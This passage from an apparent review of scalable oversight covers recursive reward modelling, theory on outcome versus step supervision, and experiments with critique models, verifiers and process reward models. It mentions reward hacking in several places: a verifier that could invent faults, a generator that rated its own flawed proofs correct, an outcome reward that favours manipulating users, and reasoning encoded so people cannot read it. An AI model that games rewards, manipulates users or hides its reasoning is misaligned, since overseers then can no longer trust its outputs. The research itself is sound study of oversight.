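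Splitting a question into steps reduces error a great deal at first, but past a certain point extra steps add more error than they remove. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each step as a choice among m options. They argue that the error of one choice grows as m<sup>2/d</sup>, where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and d = 3. Choosing directly gives an error proportional to 1,000<sup>2/3</sup> = 100. Three successive choices among ten options give 3 × 10<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 14, and ten choices between two options give about 16. An expert who writes out every trivial step may therefore teach a worse procedure than one who splits the problem into a few larger choices.

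### Plans, objections and alternating quantifiers

The mathematical case for RRM is an analogy that Leike and colleagues credit to Irving and colleagues (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a behaviour x and the user judges whether it is good. This resembles solving the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x) is true", where φ is the user's judgement. One round of recursion adds a second agent, which looks for objections. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is a behaviour x that survives every objection y". Each further round adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

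The comparison with P and NP concerns the simplest formula. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Twenty points allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> round trips, but checking one takes only 20 look-ups. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Leike and colleagues take this as support for Assumption 2, that evaluating outcomes is often easier than producing them.

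The support is limited because P and NP classify formal problems by their hardest cases. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that research papers or novels are easy to check. For problems in NP, only yes answers are guaranteed to be easy to check. A person can quickly confirm a round trip that someone else has found, but nobody knows a short, general way to confirm that a network has no round trip. A user faces a similar problem in confirming that a plan has no serious flaw.

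Leike and colleagues also point out that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and suggest that RRM could therefore cover a very general range of tasks. But being able to write a task as a formula does not mean that agents and a user can carry it out. In the comparison with NP, x and y have limited length and the user can evaluate φ quickly, whereas mathematical statements often range over infinitely many numbers, and no general procedure can decide the truth of every such statement.

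The analogy also treats the judge and the assistant as infallible. "For every objection" means that no successful objection exists, but a real assistant searches for objections and may miss some. If it finds the fatal flaw in 90% of bad plans and the agent tries 1,000 bad plans during training, about 100 will get through, and training will reward whatever those plans have in common. The 90% rate would fall as the agent learned to produce the kinds of plan that the assistant misjudges.

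Errors could also pass from one round to the next. Leike and colleagues (2018) compare RRM to a proof by induction: if the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps the user to train another aligned agent, then every agent in the sequence is aligned. But induction requires each step to hold exactly, and training can only make it hold approximately. A simple model is e<sub>k</sub> = a·e<sub>k−1</sub> + b, where e<sub>k</sub> is the error rate of agent k, a is the factor by which each round multiplies the previous agent's error rate, and b is the new error added in each round. With b = 1% and a = 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 2%. With a = 1.5, it passes 13% by the fifth agent. Leike and colleagues do not estimate such a factor, but they suggest ways to reduce it, such as using ensembles of agents or training agents to look for mistakes.

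Ensembles help less if their members make the same mistakes. Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), calculates the effect for chains of reasoning. With a 3% chance of error at each of 12 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97<sup>12</sup>, or about 31%. If the model instead generates three independent candidates for each step and takes the majority, that chance is at most 3.2%. Guo reports a measured value of about 4.7% and attributes the difference to correlation between the candidates. In RRM, agents that began as copies of one model would probably also share some blind spots.

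### Learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt can recover the rewards for the individual steps. Similarly, a reader can learn little about the price of any one item from a single shopping receipt that shows only the total, but can work out all the prices from many such receipts for different baskets.

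In the theorem, an existing policy π<sub>off</sub> has produced n trajectories, each a sequence of H situations and actions with a single label R. The label equals the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. The learner has a set 𝓡 of candidate reward models, one of which is correct, and picks the model r̂ whose step rewards add up most closely to the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every policy π, up to a constant factor:

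|J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) − J(π)| ≲ H<sup>3/2</sup> · √( C<sub>sa</sub>(π, π<sub>off</sub>) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, and J<sub>r̂</sub>(π) is the estimate from the learned reward model. The coverage coefficient is

C<sub>sa</sub>(π, π<sub>off</sub>) = max<sub>h</sub> sup<sub>s,a</sub> d<sup>π</sup>(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) / d<sup>π<sub>off</sub></sup>(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>)

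where d is the probability that a policy reaches situation s at step h and takes action a there. In words, the learned step rewards predict a policy's total reward well if there are enough trajectories and if the data contain every situation and action that the policy is likely to produce. Four times as many trajectories halve the error. If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

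The theorem leads to a procedure in which a developer splits the data in half, fits the reward model to the totals in one half, uses the model to add step rewards to the other half, and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that are powers of H. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

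The coverage condition can hold even if the data lack the complete trajectories that the new policy will produce. For example, a task might consist of 20 successive choices between two options, where the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. If the data come from random choices, each option appears half the time at every step, so C<sub>sa</sub> is at most 2. But any particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million trajectories, so a theorem that required coverage of whole sequences would be almost useless here.

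For language models, the advantage can disappear. A language model's situation is usually all the text so far, so the last situation and action together determine the whole trajectory. Covering the final step then requires covering complete texts, and C<sub>sa</sub> can grow exponentially with length. Weaker coverage conditions, which compare policies only in ways the candidate models can distinguish, might help if those models treat many differently worded texts alike.

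### Outcomes that are not totals

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much more data is needed without step labels in the same additive case. They proved that, with good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy requires about H<sup>4</sup>/ε² trajectories, and gave an algorithm that achieves this rate. Learning from step rewards requires fewer trajectories by a factor of H, so for 20 steps, outcome labels require roughly 20 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier result of Jia and colleagues allows for a gap of this type. Ren and Xie also showed that the same rate holds if people only state which of two trajectories they prefer, as they often do in reward modelling.

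The result changes when success requires every step to be right. The label is then the product of the step rewards, so a single 0 makes it 0. Ren and Xie proved that any learner working from a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> trajectories, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage and predictable transitions. For 20 steps, that is about a million. If each step in the data is right half the time, nearly every trajectory fails, and a failure does not show which steps were wrong.

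A correct-or-incorrect label can fit the additive form if the whole reward arrives at the last step and the final situation records whether all the earlier steps were right. In the same example, however, only about one in 2<sup>H</sup> trajectories in the data reaches the situation "everything right so far", so the coverage coefficient becomes exponential. Jia and colleagues' positive result is therefore compatible with Ren and Xie's negative one, because the example violates one or the other of the assumptions behind the positive result. Written reasoning probably falls between these extremes, because a model can notice an error and correct it before giving its answer.

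Feedback on parts of a task can reduce this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides a task of H steps into m segments and gives feedback on each. If the feedback is a yes or no, the bounds contain a factor of exp(H·r<sub>max</sub>/2m), where r<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible step reward. With H = 20 and r<sub>max</sub> = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for one segment but only 7.4 for five. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in each segment, extra segments hardly help. With yes-or-no feedback, then, judging a proof in a few large pieces might provide much of the benefit of judging every line.

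Learning from outcome rewards can be difficult even on short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather new data as they train. They constructed a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features in the reward function. With step rewards, about d²/ε² samples are enough. They also gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes whenever a modest dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do.

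Chen and colleagues give an example in which a learner fits a reward model separately and then explores according to that model. The learner can become trapped in regions where it gathers no useful data, and in the worst case it never learns a good policy. Their method avoids this by fitting the reward model and the estimates of future reward together. Leike and colleagues recommend that the user keep giving judgements during training, but the example suggests this may not be enough unless the policy also explores where the reward model is uncertain.

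In *The Critical Horizon*, a single-author preprint, Emadi (2026) is more pessimistic about early steps. In its model, each later step multiplies the detectable difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor η below 1, leaving η<sup>k</sup> of it after k steps. One example is a semiconductor factory with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, final tests can identify faults only in roughly the last 47 stages, and doubling the number of wafers would add about four more. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages, so final tests can cover all 50. Emadi states that this setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

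The blurring assumption also makes early mistakes less important. If good and bad early steps lead to nearly the same outcomes, an undetected early mistake hardly changes the chance of success under the current policy. Outcome training would then miss many unsound early steps but lose little performance, which is a problem mainly for people who want the reasoning itself to be sound.

### A claimed ratio of n to ln n

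Guo's thesis considers training a verifier to decide whether a chain of n steps reaches the right answer. Guo claims that this takes more examples with outcome labels than with step labels, by a factor of order n/ln n. If the unknown constant factor is 1, the formula gives about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. In Guo's own experiment on mathematics problems with about 14 steps, the measured ratio was 4.8.

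The claim requires what Guo calls chain non-redundancy, which means that the set of possible models must include two that give the same answers equally often but reach them through different steps. If no such pair exists, Guo argues, step labels help by at most a constant factor. Guo points out that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues. They study how to learn a policy under a coverage condition, and their result permits gaps that are powers of the length. A ratio of n/ln n is smaller than n, so their result permits it.

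The claimed ratio does not follow from the two bounds the thesis derives it from. After T training examples of n steps each, the verifier's error is at most d·n·ln(T/n)/T with step labels and at least d·n·ln(T)/T without them, where d measures the complexity of the set of models. Dividing the second bound by the first gives ln(T)/ln(T/n), which is about 1.5 for 20 steps and 10,000 examples, not 6.7. Guo also acknowledges that d can be around a billion for a model with eight billion parameters, which makes the bounds uninformative for realistic amounts of data. Ren and Xie's extra factor of H is better supported, since their upper and lower bounds match, but their paper is also a preprint only a few months old.

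### Readability, trust and the price of labels

Rewarding results alone can sometimes make a model's written reasoning carry information about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 preprint, proves this for a model that writes a reasoning trace before giving a verdict. The trace must contain information about the steps if the model cannot settle the verdict before it starts writing, its verdicts are usually right, and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct. However, a person may not be able to read that information, which could be encoded in an odd choice of words, for instance.

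Hanneke and colleagues' model of copying has a similar gap. The intermediate symbols need not mean anything to a person, and the last symbol may depend on the question alone. A learner can therefore reproduce every step even if the steps don't explain the answer. None of the theorems on copying or rewarding measures interpretability.

These results also do not establish that a trained system deserves trust. Jia and colleagues assume that each label equals the true total reward, and Ren and Xie allow random errors that average out. If a judge prefers persuasive but wrong answers, the errors do not average out, and with more data the policy only learns the judge's preferences more accurately. The guarantees for copying likewise assume that the expert is worth copying.

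The theorems also cover only the number of training examples, not the work of labelling them. If Guo's ratio were right, one 20-step example with step labels would replace about 6.7 examples with outcome labels. But it would need 20 judgements instead of 6.7, so step labels would be cheaper only if judging one step cost less than about a third as much as judging a whole result.

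## Experiments that broke tasks into parts or gave evaluators help

The theorems assume that someone can divide a task into steps or judge its result. Only experiments can show whether people can do this on real tasks and how long it takes them. The earliest tests used a program in place of a person. In later tests, researchers hired people to judge book summaries and computer code, and in 2025 the AI company DeepSeek automated much of the judging again.

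### Learning to split artificial tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64. Another was to work out where a number from 1 to 64 ends up after many repeats of a given shuffle. A question about ten shuffles can be split into asking where the number lands after five and where it goes from there after five more. In iterated amplification, one model learns to imitate the subquestions an expert asks, but in these experiments a short program replaced the expert.

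The second model, which answers directly, learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The splitting program, which supplied the expert input, answered 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, at least 400 times as many.

This saving could make expert reasoning easier to imitate, but it may be smaller on real tasks. The program's splits were always valid, and Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. They expect to need far more examples for realistic tasks, where even modelling the expert's choices might require a good language model.

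### Copying and rewarding on the same book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A fixed program again divided the task. It cut each book into about 200 passages for the model to summarise, joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, and had the model summarise the joined text. It repeated the joining and summarising, usually for two more rounds, until one summary covered the whole book.

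Because the division was fixed, the experiment could compare imitation with reinforcement learning on the same steps. For imitation, hired labellers wrote summaries and the model learned to reproduce them. For reinforcement learning, labellers chose the better of two summaries, and their choices trained a reward model. Each summary received a separate reward, so a passage summary received no extra reward if it later led to a good summary of the whole book.

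For the final evaluation, labellers read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Reinforcement learning beat imitation clearly in the largest model (175 billion parameters) and by less in a model with six billion. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of summaries written by people.

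The models trained by reinforcement learning had also received much more data, so Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test with the smaller model on single passages. They estimated that a demonstration took 6.5 minutes, including reading time. A comparison took 1.8 minutes, partly because labellers could compare several summaries after reading a passage once. The table uses these figures to estimate labelling time.

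| Labels | Estimated labelling time | Quality of passage summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | About the same as the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About the same as the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Clearly below the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Best of the four |

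The mixed data matched or beat pure imitation with about 64% of the labelling time. After the first 10,000 or so demonstrations, extra comparisons improved the model more than extra demonstrations did, even though a comparison contains at most one bit of information and a demonstration may contain thousands. This result is relevant to the objection that a model learns less from a judgement than from a demonstration because a judgement contains less information. Imitation was still useful at the start, since every reinforcement learning run began from a model trained on demonstrations. The 64% estimate also excludes computation.

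Whether the model learned by copying or by reward, a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage. Wu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the decomposition. It depends on keeping the decomposition in the finished system, and they did not distil their system into a single model.

The experiment matches neither 2018 proposal exactly. The imitating model copied people's summaries but not their choices about how to divide a book. Wu and colleagues say that their method can count as RRM if the lower summaries are seen as help for the person judging a higher one. This help saved time, because reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. But the labellers judged each higher summary against the summaries below it, not against the book, so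 a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could earn full reward. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, but their models could not read enough text at once, and the change would have complicated the labelling.

Some books are also hard to divide this way. A detail in a mystery novel may become important only chapters later, and a growing resentment may appear in many hints, each too small to include in a summary of one passage. Wu and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Ought, called it an open question how far natural tasks can be divided.

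### Repairing visible steps

Reppert and colleagues had developers at Ought break questions about scientific papers into steps by hand. An existing language model carried out each step from a written prompt, so nobody trained a model to imitate the steps or rewarded one for carrying them out.

For example, one program had to state which placebo a clinical trial used. The developer might start with two steps, finding the relevant section and then answering from it. If an answer was wrong, a display of every call to the model showed whether the program had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then improved the faulty step, perhaps by having the program first list the experiments in the paper and then query the model about each one separately.

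The refined programs did better than simpler ones on papers held back for testing. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at identifying placebos, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing research.

These results support the practical case for interpretability, because the developers used the visible steps to find and repair faults. They are weaker evidence on whether dividing tasks in itself improves performance, since the developers could also change the prompts and the model's context. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better, so models that already handle long texts well might gain less. The developers also had the correct answers throughout and used them to decide which steps needed work. They would need another way to detect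 faults in tasks where nobody knows the answer.

### Critiques for human judges

Research on assisted evaluation started with pointing out flaws in short texts, a narrower task than judging a whole novel. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used supervised fine-tuning on human-written critiques to train models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The human judge's assistant was therefore trained by imitation, whereas RRM would give that role to an agent trained by reward.

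Labellers had to find as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. They were also stricter, criticising 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and giving an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

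Labellers who make more criticisms don't necessarily judge better, because they might be accepting false complaints. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues asked some labellers to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. Labellers with help therefore found more real flaws without a noticeable drop in the share of valid complaints, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

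The models could also detect flaws that they failed to explain. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose between several summaries. In the first, the model chose the summary it rated least likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious and valid the critique was, and the summary with the least serious criticism won. The model's own ratings selected better summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them showed no clear sign of closing. This gap matters for RRM because a human judge can use only the flaws that the assistant explains.

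Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the 2018 proposal by training a critic with reinforcement learning. The critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, then rated several critiques of the altered code. These ratings were used to train CriticGPT's reward model.

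CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false or trivial criticisms than the model alone. They improved on the model's reviews mainly by filtering out those criticisms, and did not find more of the serious problems than it did.

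The critic also worked outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because reviewers in the first test saw only answers the critic had flagged.

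Critics trained only on ratings for unaltered code did much worse than critics whose training included inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to refer to. This complicates the assumption that judging is easier than doing, because raters would have agreed more without a planted bug if judging critiques were always easy. Planting a subtle, realistic flaw in a long research plan may also be much harder than planting a bug in a short program.

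Neither team trained a new policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues say that training models with and without this help would have been expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They call critique only the first step of RRM and say they do not know whether it can support the full procedure.

### A verifier and a check on the verifier

DeepSeek carried out the missing stage in mathematics by training a model to write proofs, with another model's judgements as the reward (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Comparing final answers would not have been enough, because many proof problems have no numerical answer and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning.

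1. A language model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. Apart from a check on format, its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.
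3. This reward had a loophole, since the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's analyses too, and a meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
4. A generator learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. It also had to assess its own proof, and earned reward if this assessment was accurate and well supported.
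5. As the generator improved, it produced proofs with subtler errors. The researchers labelled some of these proofs, trained a better verifier on them, and repeated the cycle.

The generator's reward, again leaving out the format check, was 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score). A correct proof with a correct assessment earned 1. A generator that wrote a worthless proof could earn up to 0.24 if it correctly explained the fatal flaw, but nothing if it rated the proof perfect. The researchers added the self-assessment term because they had found that a generator asked to check its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

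Models gradually took over the labelling from people. Mathematicians at first provided the labels, and later reviewed faults that several runs of the verifier had suggested. In the last two rounds, models labelled all the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses giving the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. In the general procedure, the researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

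The strongest evidence for the finished system is its performance on competition problems, as graded by mathematicians. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system generated 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It could then revise the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

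Other results are less independent. Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to show that their generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 simpler problems, although they had trained the generator to score well with successive versions of that verifier. They also used the meta-verifier to show that its feedback had raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

The training resembles RRM because a model trained on an easier task can improve the evaluator of a harder one. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier helps to train the verifier, which then helps to train the generator. The stage in which mathematicians reviewed suggested faults is especially close to the 2018 proposal. The fully automatic rounds are further from it, because RRM keeps a person's assisted judgement in every round. DeepSeek's mathematicians influenced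 the automatic rounds mainly through the scoring rules and labels they had provided earlier.

The system also blurs the distinction between supervising results and supervising steps. The verifier gives the finished proof one score, unlike the reward models that score each step separately. But a proof consists of written steps, so the verifier has to examine them to judge the result. For tasks of this kind, outcome evaluation includes feedback on the reasoning that the model presents, though not necessarily on any other computation that led to the proof. Most tasks do not produce a result that includes such a complete justification.

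### Errors between levels

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. In the experiments, the answer depended on how well each level could check the one below.

In the artificial tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each level of division, because answering a harder question correctly required several correct subanswers. If two subanswers each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the combined answer would be wrong about 2% of the time. After five such levels with no checking, the figure would exceed 27%. The experiment had several protections against this. The splitting program made no mistakes, received exact answers to the simplest questions, and could test some subanswers. For example, if the model suggested a first stop on a route, the program checked that a direct link led there before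 using the suggestion.

The book summaries had no such checks, and their errors compounded. Wu and colleagues found significantly lower ratings for whole-book summaries than for any of the smaller tasks. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance. The model had too little of the chapter as context and summarised this as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level who saw only that summary could not have known it was wrong.

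Poor summaries also made the judgements less reliable. Labellers agreed less often when they worked from less coherent text, so the reward was noisier at higher levels. Training on all levels of the book did no better than training on the first group of passages and their combined summary. The last of the large models trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline or rule out a programming error, so it is weak evidence against recursion in general. They also noticed, though they did not measure this systematically, that more training on single passages led to better summaries at the next level.

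Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which language models got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. A recursive evaluator could similarly receive accurate reports on a novel's plot, characters and prose and still misjudge the book.

The critique studies cover a single level of help. They show that an assistant can help a person miss fewer flaws, but it can also add false complaints. Random false complaints would partly cancel out in a large set of labels, but consistent ones would teach the next policy to avoid things that are not faults. McAleese and colleagues warn that new biases of this kind could make training worse. They could adjust how many problems their critic reported, trading missed flaws against false complaints, but did not know which balance would produce the best policy.

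DeepSeek's procedure offers some evidence that repeated checking can keep errors under control over several rounds of training. But the analyses come from the same model, so they share its blind spots. If the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of error at all, more analyses will not help. The automatic procedure will label the flawed proof as correct, and the next verifier will learn from that label. The mathematicians' grading shows that such errors did not prevent strong results on the 24 competition problems in Shao and colleagues' most demanding test. They would be harder to discover in work that experts cannot grade reliably without help, which is what Leike and colleagues proposed RRM for.

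## Experiments that rewarded steps or final answers

Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, a step-level reward model scores each step of a solution separately, which turns process feedback into a reward. Most comparisons of step-level and final-answer rewards come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps.

### How the two kinds of reward model work

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a right answer with a wrong step. A man called Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One of their models answered in two steps:

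1. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. "There are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer is right, but the reason in step 2 is nonsense. A program that checks only the final answer labels this solution correct, while a person who checks the steps labels step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect.

Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models to predict a label after every step of a solution. For the outcome-trained model, every step of a solution had the same label, which recorded whether the solution ended in the right answer. Its score partway through therefore estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. For the step-trained model, the label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct.

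Developers can use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A step-level model must first combine its step scores into one score per solution, for instance by multiplying them. If it gives Tyrion's two steps probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 of being correct, his solution scores 0.095 and would lose to a two-step solution with 0.90 for each step, which scores 0.81. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67.

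Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome-level from step-level rewards by when they arrive. With outcome-level rewards, the policy receives a single reward for the whole response after its last word. With step-level rewards, it receives a reward R<sub>k</sub> at the end of each step k, and training maximises the expected value of R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>K</sub>. Step-level rewards make credit assignment easier, but a policy can raise the sum by writing more steps, so designers often have to limit or average the rewards.

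### School mathematics

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on 1,319 school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found at least one wrong step. The table shows the main results, for which the policy wrote 96 solutions per problem and the system chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

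| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
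| Imitation of written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows give the paper's best-known result. Rewarding right answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation did, using one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human-supplied labels per question instead of hundreds, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. These error estimates are rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate for rewarding right answers would be 7.9% if both annotators had to report an error and 31.7%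 if one was enough. For imitation, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

This result supports the 2018 expectation that imitation gives people reasoning they can follow, at least to the extent that correct steps make reasoning easier to follow. It is less clear that imitation is necessary. The policy that learned from an outcome-trained reward model had five worked examples in its prompt but never trained on human-written steps or step labels, and its rate of faulty reasoning was still only 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested the outcome-trained reward model on solutions that people had checked. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time. The model may learn to check steps, despite training only on outcomes, because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer.

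They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied, and an outcome-trained reward model would then learn to favour the manipulation.

The bottom two rows come closest to isolating the effect of step rewards because both policies began with imitation, but the rows also differ in which reward model chose among the solutions. Their results are nearly the same. However, the step-trained reward model learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions, while the outcome-trained one learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems.

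Imitation also made it easier to tell which answers to rely on. When the imitating policy skipped the 30% of questions on which the step-trained reward model was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, roughly a fivefold reduction. Doing the same cut the error rate only threefold for the policy trained on right answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that sound steps give the reward model better evidence, but they did not test this explanation.

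### Harder mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Leike was a co-author. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and the model was GPT-4 before its training on human feedback. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The final dataset contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

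The researchers mostly gave labellers solutions that the current step-level reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

They then used each reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out test problems. The step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems and the outcome-trained model for 72.4%, while majority voting got 69.6% right. The step-trained model's advantage grew with the number of candidate solutions. It also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where choosing among 100 solutions per question gave the right answer 72.9% of the time with step training, 63.8% with outcome training and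 61.3% with majority voting.

A larger N is a stronger test of a reward model because the N solutions are more likely to include a bad one with a high score. On the easiest problems, the outcome-trained model did slightly worse as N increased, while the step-trained model did not. But the step-trained model could also accept wrong steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The policy counted five favourable outcomes in 30 and answered 1/6, and the reward model accepted every step. The right answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either.

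These large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models. The large step-level reward model took the place of human labellers, and the researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- **Step labels:** the large model marked each step up to the first mistake.
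- **Judged outcome:** the solution counted as correct only if the large model accepted every step.
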